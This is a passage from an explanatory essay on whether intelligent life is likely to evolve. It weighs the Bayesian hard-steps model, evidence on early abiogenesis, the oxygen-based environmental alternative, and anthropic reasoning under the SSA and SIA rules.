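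The dates themselves are compatible with intelligence being common. If each of the four transitions had an expected time of 1 billion years, about 76 percent of planets like Earth would produce intelligence within the window. Infinitely hard transitions fit Earth's four dates only 1.7 times better than these 1-billion-year transitions do. Someone who considered only these two possibilities, and began with even odds, would still give the 1-billion-year one a 37 percent chance after seeing the dates.

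The posterior is so much more pessimistic because the optimistic case requires all four expected times to be around a billion years, which is unlikely under a prior that lets each be anything up to 10<sup>10</sup> billion years. This is Carter's argument from coincidence again, with the prior determining how big the coincidence is. Anyone with a biological reason to expect each transition to take about a billion years can reject the log-uniform prior and most of the conclusion with it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that a different model could overturn their result, but say it would have to explain why several transitions took so long without appealing to luck.

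### The test case of early life

Researchers have argued longest about priors for abiogenesis. Unlike intelligence, life appeared early, and many people have inferred that it starts easily. In 2002 the astrophysicists Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded with 95 percent confidence that the chance of life arising on an Earth-like planet is more than 13 percent.

Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, traced this confidence to Lineweaver and Davis's prior. They had divided time into intervals of 200 million years and treated every possible chance of life arising in an interval as equally likely. This makes a chance between 0 and 2 percent only as plausible as one between 49 and 51 percent, and gives almost no weight to chances as small as one in a million. The prior was therefore partly responsible for their confident conclusion that life isn't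 rare.

When Brewer used a log-uniform prior instead, the best fit was an expected time about as long as life actually took, but the curve levelled off above zero at longer times. Brewer assumed that life took 250 million of the 4.3 billion years available. If life is extraordinarily rare, the chance of it starting that early on a planet with observers is about 6 percent, so we would have been "moderately lucky, but not obscenely so".

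Even 4.3 billion years may be too long, since intelligence needs time to evolve after life begins. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011) includes a minimum time for this. It takes the latest time life could have started for us to exist and divides it by the time by which life had started, counting both from when Earth became habitable. This ratio, the paper's main result, is how much better very easy abiogenesis explains the early date than very hard abiogenesis does.

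In the optimistic case, life started within 0.2 billion years and could have started at any point in the first 3 billion, so the ratio of the second figure to the first is 15. In one conservative case, the first reliable evidence of life is 0.8 billion years after the planet became habitable, and intelligence needs at least 3.1 billion years after life begins. Life then had to start within 0.9 billion years for intelligence to have evolved by now, so the ratio is only 1.1. A ratio of 300 requires assuming that life started within 10 million years, for which there is no direct evidence.

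Spiegel and Turner then tried three priors on the optimistic case. A prior uniform over rates implied that abiogenesis was easy, and one uniform over expected times implied that it was hard, both almost regardless of the data. The date of life's origin had much influence only under the third prior, which was log-uniform. With that prior, they found a 12 percent chance that the expected time for life to arise was over a billion years. The prior excluded expected times above 1,000 billion years, and a higher limit would have raised that figure.

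### Does a date of 4.2 billion years settle it?

Spiegel and Turner had to guess how long intelligence takes to evolve. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, estimated this from the dates too. He tried to avoid the argument over priors by comparing only two extremes, in which life typically starts very quickly or very slowly relative to Earth's timeline.

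Kipping's formula follows from the hard-steps model. Let *T* be the habitable window and *t* the time by which life had appeared, and suppose intelligence was a hard step. If life was quick, intelligence was equally likely to appear at any time in the window, so the probability density for its appearing today is 1/*T*. If life was also hard, the dates of the two steps are like two random points in the window, and the density for the first falling before *t* and the second today is 2*t*/*T*<sup>2</sup>. Dividing the first density by the second gives odds of *T*/(2*t*) in favour of quick life. The odds rise if intelligence was easier, so he treats the result as a minimum.

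With a window of 5.3 billion years, microfossils from 3.465 billion years ago give odds of about 3 to 1. Carbon traces from 4.1 billion years ago, which are more disputed, give about 9 to 1. Neither reaches 10 to 1, a conventional threshold for strong evidence.

In 2024 Edmund Moody and colleagues dated the last universal common ancestor, the most recent organism from which all known life descends, to about 4.2 billion years ago. They used genes that had duplicated before that ancestor lived, and calibrated their molecular clock with fossils and isotopes. Kipping (2025) put this date into his formula in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* and got odds of 13 to 1 in favor of rapid abiogenesis. The odds rise to 15 to 1 if the biosphere has a longer future. They stay at least 10 to 1 however long the biosphere has left, even if an unknown civilization existed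 535 million years ago.

Kipping warns that the new date may not hold up. At the late end of its 95 percent range, 4.09 billion years ago, the odds would be about 8 to 1. The formula also treats everything between the first life and human intelligence as one step, but a hard first step tends to come earlier when several others follow it. Carter showed that the most likely date for the *r*th of *n* hard steps is (*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1) of the way through the window, which puts a hard first step at the beginning. If complex cells, sex and intelligence were all hard, the odds in favour of life starting quickly are about 7 to 1 instead of 13 to 1, so the supposed minimum doesn't hold for someone who accepts that longer list of hard steps.

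Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, later worked out how the competing formulas are related. Brewer's earlier formula assumes we know that intelligent observers exist today and uses only the date life began as evidence. Kipping's also counts today's date as evidence. Combining them adds another factor, the chance that anyone exists anywhere. This factor rules out only rates so low that even a universe full of planets would probably contain no one. On this analysis, early abiogenesis is still compatible with life being rare.

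The evidence for quick abiogenesis is now fairly good, but odds of 7 or 13 to 1 can't overcome a strong prior belief that life is hard to start. Odds of 13 to 1 would raise a prior probability of 1 percent that life starts easily to only about 12 percent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that evidence of life within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would be enough to conclude that abiogenesis isn't extremely rare. Rocks that old are scarce, and molecular clocks aren't nearly that precise.

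### Why the later steps are unaffected

If life starts easily, that tells us little about how hard it is to get from microbes to people, because each transition has its own rate. We would still need to explain why complex cells took about 2 billion years and intelligence nearly as long again.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with a model of only two transitions, the origin of life and the origin of complex cells. They allowed the first to have taken anywhere from no time to 900 million years, and the second from 800 million to 2.8 billion years. Easy abiogenesis became quite plausible, but the posterior probability that the two transitions had a better than 1 percent chance of happening in time was only 16 percent. The probability that this chance was better than one in a trillion was just 54 percent. Most of the difficulty had moved to the origin of complex cells.

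An earlier date for complex cells would be only weak evidence that they were likely to evolve. *Re-evaluating the probability of the emergence of intelligence using suitable terrestrial data* (Stevenson and Barrs) cites estimates that they emerged 2.3 to 2 billion years ago, compared with 1.8 billion in the main calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that even if complex cells had emerged 3 billion years ago, the expected time for them to evolve could still be more than 1,000 billion years. A second, independent origin of complex cells would be much stronger evidence, because an extremely improbable event is very unlikely to happen twice.

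For intelligence, Kipping reached a much milder conclusion than Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. He found odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than it did on Earth, compared with the average over all possible rates. The single-step example suggests a similar result, because a late date rules out intelligence evolving quickly but barely helps distinguish a slow step from a nearly impossible one. Brewer and colleagues also describe our late arrival as weak evidence that intelligence rarely evolves.

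Kipping also used a different prior, arguing that nobody can choose the limits of a log-uniform prior objectively. He showed that moving one limit from a thousand billion years to a million billion changes the results substantially. He instead considered the fraction *f* of reruns of Earth's history that would succeed, and gave it the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to 1/√(*f*(1 − *f*)). This prior needs no arbitrary limits, favours values near 0 and 1 over those in the middle, and treats optimists and pessimists symmetrically.

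Because of that symmetry, the Jeffreys prior gives little weight to extreme rarity. Before any dates are considered, it gives a 6 percent chance that fewer than 1 percent of reruns would succeed, and less than a one-in-a-million chance that fewer than one in a trillion would. The log-uniform prior with four transitions gives that last possibility a 61 percent chance. A biologist who thinks a transition may have needed many simultaneous accidents has no reason to accept million-to-one odds against such rarity, even though Kipping calls the Jeffreys prior objective. Both priors are reasonable ways to express ignorance, but they differ enormously in the probabilities they give to possibilities that the dates can't distinguish.

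### Can Earth's odds apply to other planets?

All of these calculations concern planets like Earth, and some concern only reruns of Earth's history. Lineweaver, by then a critic of this kind of reasoning about intelligence, reviewed Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' work in the journal Inference. He compared the method to giving a crow a series of puzzles of unknown difficulty and timing each solution. In his analogy, we are like a crow 40 minutes into a 50-minute test, and the results apply to crows on other planets only if such crows exist.

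Lineweaver sees little reason to expect complex cells, sex or human-like intelligence elsewhere, because hundreds of other lineages on Earth evolved none of them. He likens the calculation to using the date of the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation, to estimate when it would happen on another planet. He thinks our ancestors' transitions seem like the important ones only because they led to us.

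Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly anticipated this. They argue that if there were a much easier route to intelligence that avoided these transitions, most intelligent species would have taken it, and we should expect to have taken it too. This assumes that we are a typical intelligent species.

Hanson replied to Lineweaver in a letter to Inference (2022), offering two ways to draw conclusions about other planets from Earth. The first assumes that the chance of producing a civilization like ours varies from planet to planet. Planets with a higher chance produce civilizations more often, so a planet that produced one probably had a higher chance than most. If Earth's chance was still tiny, there can't be many planets with a much better one.

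Hanson assumes planets' chances of success follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale of orders of magnitude. If its standard deviation is a factor of ten, the typical successful planet's chance is about 200 times the typical planet's. Earth's odds would then greatly overstate the odds for most other planets. But we can't turn this into an actual estimate without knowing how widely the chances vary, and we have seen only one success.

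His second argument relies on the absence of visible civilizations rather than on Earth's dates. He assumes that a civilization at our level has at least a one-in-a-million chance of becoming permanently visible across its galaxy within 10 million years. Our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, and we see no such civilization around any of them. He allows for an expected number of up to 1,000 visible civilizations and concludes that fewer than 1 in 200 stars have produced life at our level. This is very cautious, because if the expected number were 1,000, we would almost certainly see at least one. An expected number of three, which would leave a 5 percent chance of seeing none, lowers the limit to about 1 in 70,000. Both limits are compatible with many civilizations in the galaxy, and both depend on a guess about how often civilizations become visible.

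In his answer, Lineweaver rejected the category of "advanced life". He said people use the term for humans alone and exclude our closest relatives, which he thinks resemble us more than anything on another planet could. He compared humans to Asian elephants, which evolved only once on Earth and which nobody expects to find on other planets. He also pointed out that life evolved on separate continents for tens of millions of years without human ancestors, and none of those continents produced a species like ours.

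Lineweaver's elephant comparison proves less than he suggests. A species is a particular branch of one family tree, so it can't appear twice. But Hanson defined his group by two abilities, controlling nuclear power and practising spaceflight, and an organism with no human ancestors could in principle have both. Lineweaver's argument from the separate continents is better, because it uses evidence about how often evolution produces such abilities. If he is right that it rarely does, intelligence like ours is at least as rare as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think, though for reasons that don't depend on the dates.

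## The case that nothing was improbable: late environments and lost lineages

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues said that a rival model would have to explain, without appealing to luck, why several transitions took so long. In a February 2025 paper in Science Advances, Mills and colleagues, a team of geobiologists and astronomers, propose that Earth's environment caused the delays. They argue that humans evolved at roughly the expected time, because for most of its history Earth couldn't have supported people or several of the organisms people descend from. Each transition may have come fairly soon after conditions allowed it.

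They claim only that the same history has a second, testable explanation, not that they have refuted the hard-steps model or that *Homo sapiens* was bound to appear. Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist* called the paper a qualitative review, and the paper gives no estimate of how likely each transition was.

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence usually evolves quickly because he couldn't think of a reason for such a long delay on Earth. Mills and colleagues reply that geologists can easily think of several. If the first customer enters a shop at five past nine, we can't tell whether customers are rare without knowing when the shop opened. Carter in effect assumed that Earth had been suitable for intelligent life ever since it formed.

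On this view, a change in the environment removes an obstacle to an innovation, but the innovation still has to evolve. The environment can therefore explain why a transition didn't happen earlier, but we need other evidence to tell whether the transition was likely once it became possible.

### What each transition had to wait for

The main obstacle was a lack of oxygen. Earth's air had almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, when the amount rose permanently above 0.001 percent of today's level, a change known as the Great Oxidation Event. Oxygen then stayed low for more than a billion years, at 1 to 10 percent of today's level on most estimates and below 1 percent on others. It settled near its present level only about 420 to 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of Earth's history so far had passed.

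The table lists the conditions Mills and colleagues give for their five candidate steps. Dates are in billions of years before the present, and the last column is in billions of years.

| Transition | What it needed | When Earth provided it | When it had happened | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Oceans, and no sterilizing impacts | 4.5–3.9 | By 3.7 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | Possibly cooler seas, or more land and fresh water | Unknown | By 2.4–2.2 | Unknown |
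| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% of today's oxygen | 2.4–2.2, perhaps earlier | 1.8–1.0 | 0.4–1.4 |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% of today's oxygen | Disputed | By 0.56 | Very short, or hundreds of millions of years |
| Humans | 53–59% of today's oxygen | 0.42–0.40 | 0.0002 | 0.4 |

The wait for life would be shorter still if the last universal common ancestor really lived 4.2 billion years ago. But the physicist Paul Davies, quoted in Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025), considers the origin of life the most uncertain of the transitions. The later ones happened through Darwinian evolution, but nobody knows how non-living matter came to life, and he thinks we can't estimate the odds of an unknown process.

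The timetable is weakest for photosynthesis. Cyanobacteria, the microbes in which the oxygen-producing kind evolved, can't grow today in water hotter than about 70 to 73°C. Some chemical evidence from ancient rocks suggests that the sea was hotter than 70°C at times before 2.5 billion years ago, so cyanobacteria may not have been able to evolve until it cooled. But many climate modellers estimate that the early sea was between 0 and 40°C. In that case heat wasn't the obstacle, though a shortage of land and fresh water might have been.

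Complex cells fit the oxygen explanation better. Their last common ancestor probably used oxygen to breathe and to make steroids, but it needed very little. Watson, who still defends Carter's model, points out that complex cells seem to have appeared rather soon after the Great Oxidation Event. Kay and colleagues date the capture of the mitochondrion to around 2.2 billion years ago, which is also close to that event.

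*Prospects for biological evolution on Hycean worlds* (2025), a study of possible life on ocean planets with hydrogen-rich air, draws the opposite conclusion. It infers from a gap of about 1.2 billion years between the rise of oxygen and the origin of complex cells that oxygen probably didn't drive their evolution directly. The gap is that long only if the last common ancestor of complex cells lived little more than a billion years ago. Kay and colleagues' date for that ancestor shortens the gap to between 0.4 and 0.8 billion years.

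Even the shorter gap is a long wait for something supposedly easy. Kay and colleagues' dates also put the start of the complex cell's billion-year assembly several hundred million years before the air held any lasting oxygen. A lack of oxygen may have delayed the last part of this process, but it less convincingly explains why the rest was slow.

The estimate of how much oxygen humans need is based on the highest places where people live permanently. Fire needs even more, at least 88 percent of today's level, so a civilization that burns fuel would have been impossible for about as long as humans were. Mills and colleagues conclude that Earth has been reliably habitable for humans only during the last 9 percent of its history.

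This largely answers Carter's question about why humans didn't appear three billion years ago, but it doesn't show that they were likely to appear. Suppose Earth became fit for people 400 million years ago and stays that way for another billion years. On those assumptions, humans appeared 400 million years into a window of 1.4 billion years. A step that typically takes about half a billion years fits this date best, but only 1.3 times better than a nearly impossible step.

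Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a similar idea in their own model. They assumed that vertebrates couldn't move onto land until oxygen rose 800 million years ago, and that intelligence couldn't evolve until vertebrates reached land 340 million years ago. This made fast evolution more plausible, but over 60 percent of the posterior probability remained on expected times so long that intelligence would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving.

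That percentage seems too high, apparently because of the same mistake that affects the paper's other figures. Recalculating with the paper's stated upper limit of 10<sup>10</sup> billion years for each transition gives about 25 percent. Extreme rarity remains possible in both calculations because the prior allowed for it and the dates can't rule it out.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also argue that, with enough assumptions, anyone could build a model in which each transition was bound to happen when it did. They prefer luck as a single explanation for all the delays. Mills and colleagues need fewer separate assumptions than this objection implies, because oxygen could account for three of their five candidates. But their explanation for photosynthesis is little more than a list of possibilities.

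### What sets the pace of the environment

The environment can replace luck as an explanation only if it was likely to change as it did. Almost all the oxygen in the air comes from photosynthesis, but at first the oxygen reacted with other gases and rock about as fast as microbes produced it.

Researchers disagree about what changed. Photosynthesis may have evolved just before the Great Oxidation Event and overwhelmed the methane and hydrogen in the air within about 100,000 years. Or it may have evolved hundreds of millions of years earlier, with oxygen building up only once the slow cooling of Earth's interior had altered its volcanoes or crust. Mills and colleagues point out that in either case, oxygen needed only time to accumulate. They also cite models in which the later rise to modern levels follows from the way elements cycle between living things, water and rock.

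If so, the delay was predictable, but a version of Carter's coincidence remains. Earth took about 4.2 billion years to gain enough oxygen for humans, and the Sun will make it uninhabitable when it is about 5.6 billion years old. There is no obvious reason for a planet's chemistry and cooling to run on nearly the same timescale as its star's brightening.

Hanson made a related objection in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that any one of the transitions may have been delayed until the environment was right. But without several hard steps, he finds it hard to explain why the transitions are roughly evenly spaced, and especially why the typical gap is about as long as the time Earth has left.

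The even spacing is weak evidence, partly because researchers chose which transitions to count. The match between Earth's timescale and the Sun's is a better objection, but the coincidence is smaller than the one that troubled Carter. Biologists have almost no idea how long intelligence should take to evolve, whereas geologists have some idea how fast planets change. If oxygen could have taken anywhere from 100 million to 100 billion years to build up, with every order of magnitude equally likely, the chance of it taking within a factor of two of the time the Sun allows would be 20 percent, which is too high for the match to count for much.

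The two timescales may not be completely independent either. Life on land needs the ozone layer to protect it from ultraviolet light. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention the astrophysicist Mario Livio's suggestion that the time this layer takes to form is related to how the star evolves. If that's right, some of the coincidence disappears.

Mills and colleagues suggest that oxygen may build up much faster on other planets than it did on Earth. It may also build up too late, or never, on planets with a different mass, composition or distance from their star. They admit that nobody knows how typical Earth is. If few planets follow Earth's path in time, intelligent life could be very rare even though every biological transition was easy, because the unlikely steps would be geological.

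This possibility matters for Hanson's other objection, about the empty sky. He estimates that civilizations that expand and become visible from far away arise only about once per million galaxies. If life has no hard steps, something else must make these civilizations rare, such as a requirement that most planets don't meet from the start.

Yet Mills and colleagues predict that, if neither biology nor geology had hard steps, signs of technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. In a February 2025 update, Hanson objected that this moves the whole problem into our future, because almost every civilization at our level would have to fail before expanding, or visible expansion would have to be impossible. Mills and colleagues partly answer this by noting that most people who search for alien civilizations aren't surprised to have found none, because they have searched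 so little of the sky. But a few failed searches for signals are easier to explain than the absence of civilizations that visibly transform whole galaxies.

Other researchers have begun to take into account the possibility that evolution had no hard steps. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says that criticism by Mills and colleagues has reduced the impact of Hanson's model of expanding civilizations. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), which considers the genetic code and symbolic language as possible barriers, presents the work of Mills and colleagues as the alternative view.

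### Why an easy step could look unique

The case for hard steps rests on uniqueness as well as dates. All five of the usual candidates look like evolutionary singularities, innovations that appear only once in the known history of life. Image-forming eyes, by contrast, evolved about 40 times, which suggests that they were easy. In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler made uniqueness a requirement for any hard step. But Mills and colleagues describe several ways an easy innovation could also look unique.

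The first is that other lineages had the innovation and died out. Barrow and Tipler considered this, but argued that a trait built from many genes wouldn't vanish without leaving traces in an organism's descendants. This argument doesn't apply if the organism has no living descendants.

In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij looked for evidence of such losses. He found that innovations that seem to have happened once are significantly more likely than repeated ones to date from before 540 million years ago, as we'd expect if the evidence of repeats fades with time. He also looked at groups that had independently evolved the same fairly recent innovation, such as a shell tooth that some sea snails use to attack prey. Among the groups with a fossil record, 50 to 75 percent had five or fewer species, so they could easily disappear. Vermeij added that if two closely related lineages made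 the same innovation long ago, later mutations may have erased the genetic evidence that it arose twice.

The amoeba *Paulinella* is an example of a repeat that we might easily have missed. Its ancestor captured a cyanobacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. Plants and algae make their food in plastids, compartments that descend from a different cyanobacterium captured more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated that earlier capture as a singular event. *Paulinella* now makes some of the proteins that its captured bacterium uses, a sign that the bacterium is becoming a true part of the cell.

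Only three species of photosynthetic *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants from the older capture. Mills and colleagues think that if these amoebas had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognized them as a second origin.

They suggest that the same may have happened with complex cells. Some fossils from the long period of low oxygen look like complex cells but don't clearly belong to any known group, so a few may come from separate mergers between different microbes. But *Paulinella* doesn't show that such mergers were easy, because it was already a complex cell, able to engulf its prey, when it took in its partner. The host of the first mitochondrion probably had much less of that machinery, so capturing the mitochondrion may have been far less likely.

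An easy step could also look unique because the first lineage to take it blocked the rest. Ecologists call this a priority effect. A newcomer with a crude version of an innovation has little chance against organisms that have been improving theirs for millions of years. Timothy Lenton and Watson suggested that early cyanobacteria could have outcompeted any other microbes that were starting to produce oxygen.

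Mills and colleagues also cite work by Anthony Burnetti and William Ratcliff on the two separate systems bacteria evolved to capture light. One is based on chlorophyll and the other on retinal, a pigment also found in eyes. The chlorophyll system makes better use of the available light, while the retinal system gets more energy from each unit of protein. Neither does both well, so neither group of bacteria has driven the other out, but together they seem to leave no room for a third.

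Finally, an innovation may destroy the conditions in which it arose. Dirk Schulze-Makuch and William Bains call this "pulling up the ladder". Life began without oxygen and probably couldn't have begun with it, but some organisms later added oxygen to the air. Life may therefore have started easily four billion years ago but be unable to start today.

Some of these explanations are more convincing than others. The biologists Austin Booth and W. Ford Doolittle agree that other lineages of nearly complex cells may have existed, but they call the idea that our ancestors outcompeted them all "ecologically naive". Animals may not be unique, since at least four other groups evolved complex bodies of many cells. But animals are the only surviving group that combines a complex body with cells that can swallow other cells, and nobody knows why. Human intelligence may not be unique either.

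Extinct repeats would be direct evidence that a step was easy, but blocking and pulled-up ladders only explain why it didn't happen again. They can't explain a long wait before the first success, because they take effect only after it. Mills and colleagues therefore need late environments to explain the waits, and blocking or lost lineages to explain why the steps seem to have happened only once.

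Their argument does make uniqueness much weaker evidence of hard steps. A hard step would almost always look unique. If half of all easy steps of the same age would too, seeing a single origin only doubles the odds that a step was hard. We can't multiply that factor of two across all five candidates, because researchers selected them partly for looking unique.

Priority effects can also make intelligence less likely. Suppose the ancestors of complex life have to occupy a niche before a simpler rival closes it forever. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall modelled such evolutionary dead ends and found that, on the planets that succeed, the right step usually comes early, because it had to happen before the wrong one. If the wrong step typically takes 1 percent of a planet's habitable lifetime and the right one takes 1,000 lifetimes, only about one planet in 100,000 succeeds, and those that do succeed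 quickly. They speculate that this could have happened with the genetic code, if simpler codes were easier to reach but would have limited later evolution. A transition that happens soon after it becomes possible is therefore not always an easy one.

### Disasters as another kind of delay

Repeated disasters could also have held evolution back. According to an idea called neocatastrophism, gamma-ray bursts or similar events used to wipe out complex life all over the galaxy but have become rarer. Intelligent life would then be common but new, which would explain both why we evolved so late and why we haven't detected anyone else.

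Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall tested this with their model of disasters that undo steps. They gave each of five steps an expected time of a tenth of the planet's lifetime, so that 97 percent of planets would produce intelligence without disasters. Disasters delayed the steps vulnerable to them, but the other steps still happened early.

Earth's history doesn't fit this pattern. Gamma-ray bursts mainly harm life on land and in shallow water, yet complex cells took well over a billion years to appear in the oceans. The fossil record also doesn't show disasters repeatedly wiping out early land animals or lineages whose brains were growing. And since arrival times varied a lot in the model, some civilizations should be hundreds of millions of years ahead of us, so the model doesn't explain why we see no sign of them. The oxygen explanation avoids the first problem, because the early oceans were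 short of oxygen too.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall got a more surprising result when they combined disasters with hard steps. They assumed that more complex life is more vulnerable, because a disaster that kills everything with a large brain may spare other land animals, and one that kills all land animals may spare those in the sea. On planets that produce intelligence, the hard steps then come closer together over time, because each new kind of organism has less time than the one before to take the next step. This pattern can appear even if no disaster happens on those planets.

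Animals diversified about 550 million years ago, and plants, land vertebrates, larger brains and language followed. In the simple hard-steps model, at most one or two of these changes could have been hard steps. If the model includes disasters, more of them could have been. In Mills and colleagues' account, the rise in oxygen could explain much of this acceleration in evolution.

This flexibility weakens the argument from timing, because hard steps seem compatible with either even spacing or a rush at the end. But the last steps would be tightly bunched only if there were a high chance of a disaster that would wipe out every lineage with the latest innovation. In the most extreme version, such a disaster would be expected about every 55 million years on a planet like Earth. We can't easily tell from our own past whether the risk was that high, since we would not be here if such a disaster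 had struck our ancestors.

### Observations that could separate the views

An extinct lineage of complex cells with a separate origin would be the strongest evidence that evolving them was not a hard step. Finding one will be difficult, because the two lineages could have left similar-looking fossils, and rocks that old don't preserve genes. If *Paulinella* would be unrecognizable as a fossil, a failure to find other origins of complex cells is little evidence that there were none.

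We also don't know exactly how much oxygen the first animals needed. Estimates of 0.1 to 1 percent of today's level come mostly from the physiology of living animals. By some measurements, the air had already passed this threshold hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils, in which case oxygen alone can't explain the delay. By others, oxygen stayed near or below the threshold until around the time animals evolved, as we would expect if Mills and colleagues are right.

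A little oxygen may be worse than none for an organism that is starting to form a larger body. G. Ozan Bozdag and colleagues grew clusters of yeast cells at 0, 27 and 72 percent of today's oxygen level. The clusters became much larger at 0 and 72 percent, but stayed closer to their original size at 27 percent. Low oxygen might therefore have held animals back even after there was enough for them to breathe. Yeast is only a rough guide, because the ancestors of animals probably had whip-like tails that could move oxygen-carrying water past their cells.

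The atmospheres of planets around other stars could provide a more general test. If life itself is a hard step, few will show any sign of life. If life is easy but photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is hard, many will resemble the early Earth's atmosphere, shaped by microbes but low in oxygen. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres will be common as well, and a planet's age may determine which kind it has.

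Watson expects the second result. He told Nautilus that his new model adds environmental delays to Carter's hard steps, and that if he is right, the only signs of life astronomers find will be like those of the early Earth. Even a few planets would help resolve this disagreement. If half of all old planets with life had oxygen-rich air, the chance of finding none among ten would be about one in a thousand. But it would be hard to find ten such planets and be confident that they have life. Astronomers are already working out what future telescopes could show. *A Statistical Method for Constraining the Capability of the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (2025) concerns whether a planned NASA telescope could help determine when ozone, which forms from oxygen, appears on planets like Earth.

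If oxygen-rich atmospheres turned out to be common, that would show that life and photosynthesis, the first two biological candidates for hard steps, aren't hard, and that the build-up of oxygen isn't either. But microbes alone can fill the air with oxygen, so it wouldn't show whether complex cells, animals or intelligence usually follow. Astronomers would probably have to detect technology to learn that from a distance.

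## Whether our own existence is evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve

Finding technology on another planet would be good evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily. We already know of one planet where it evolved, but the hard-steps calculations use only the dates of our evolution and give no weight to the fact that it happened. Sandberg defends this in *Observer selection effects* by appealing to the selection effect. Other philosophers think our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

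### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main positions with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this but can't see anyone else, and you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

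Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers of your kind who actually exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, your chance was only 10 in 1,000. So the probability of heads is now

(½ × 1) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 10/1,000) = 100/101, or about 99 percent.

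Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers like you they contain. You therefore start by thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads, because it would put 100 times as many people in your position. Seeing your room number then favours heads by a factor of 100, as before, and the two effects cancel. The calculation is simpler if you count only the people who have seen what you have seen. There are ten of them either way, so the probability of heads is

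(½ × 10) ÷ (½ × 10 + ½ × 10) = ½.

SSA's answer depends on who counts as an "observer of your kind", a group known as the reference class. The answer of 100/101 assumes that this class includes the people in the higher rooms. If it includes only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, everyone in it has the same evidence as you, and SSA also gives one half. SIA gives the same answer whichever class you choose. With a wider class, a hypothesis gets more weight for containing more observers, but people with your evidence make up a smaller share of those observers, by exactly the same factor.

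### Applying the rules to evolution

Suppose that intelligent observers evolve either on one living planet in 10 or on one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, and that the universe is big enough to contain some in either case. Under SSA with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved does not by itself change the odds between these hypotheses, because every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, the same fact multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by 10<sup>999</sup>, because that hypothesis predicts that many times more observers.

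The self-indication assumption (SIA) favors the view that intelligence evolves easily by so large a factor that no ordinary evidence could outweigh it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine biological evidence that makes Hard Intelligence, their scenario in which the odds of intelligence evolving are one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy alternative. Someone who accepted SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve.

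SIA doesn't simply favour the easiest possible evolution, though. The observers that count are those who see what we see, including a planet on which intelligence took billions of years. Suppose intelligence needs one step with an expected time of β, and that it appeared 4.4 billion years into a window of 5.5 billion. The number of planets where it appears at that date is proportional to

(1/β)e<sup>−4.4/β</sup>

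which is greatest when β is also 4.4 billion years. With that expected time, intelligence evolves within the window on about 71 percent of planets. An expected time of 1 billion years makes it evolve on almost every planet, but usually too early, so only about a seventh as many observers see our date. With 100 billion years, about a ninth as many do. With 10<sup>10</sup> billion years, the figure is about one in 800 million.

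Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried SIA in their own model by weighting each combination of expected times by its probability of producing intelligent life. This weighting cancels the correction for the selection effect in their main calculation. Only combinations that lead fairly reliably to intelligence keep a high probability, and the model rules out extremely long expected times.

SIA also makes the result depend much less on the prior's upper limit. In the single-step example, the probability that intelligence had a better than 1 percent chance of evolving fell from 88 to 23 percent when that limit was raised from 1,000 billion to 10<sup>10</sup> billion years. Under SIA, that probability is above 99 percent with either limit. The choice of rule therefore affects the result more than any of the disputed dates.

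SIA favours any hypothesis that would make observers like us more numerous, not just hypotheses about biology, including the hypothesis that most rocky planets build up oxygen as Earth did.

### Reasons to count our existence

Much of the case for SIA comes from a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they put her back to sleep with a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

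"Halfers", such as the philosopher David Lewis, answer one half because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up whatever happened, so she learns nothing new by waking. "Thirders", such as Adam Elga, answer one third because she could be experiencing any of three awakenings, she can't tell them apart, and only one of them follows heads. SSA leads to the first answer and SIA to the second (Armstrong 2011, *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*).

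The halfer's answer becomes awkward if someone tells Beauty that it is Monday. She had given a probability of one half to heads and Monday, and a quarter to tails and Monday, so she must now give heads a probability of two thirds. But the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, and she would then give a probability of two thirds to heads on a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet. A thirder who learns that it is Monday gives heads a probability of one half.

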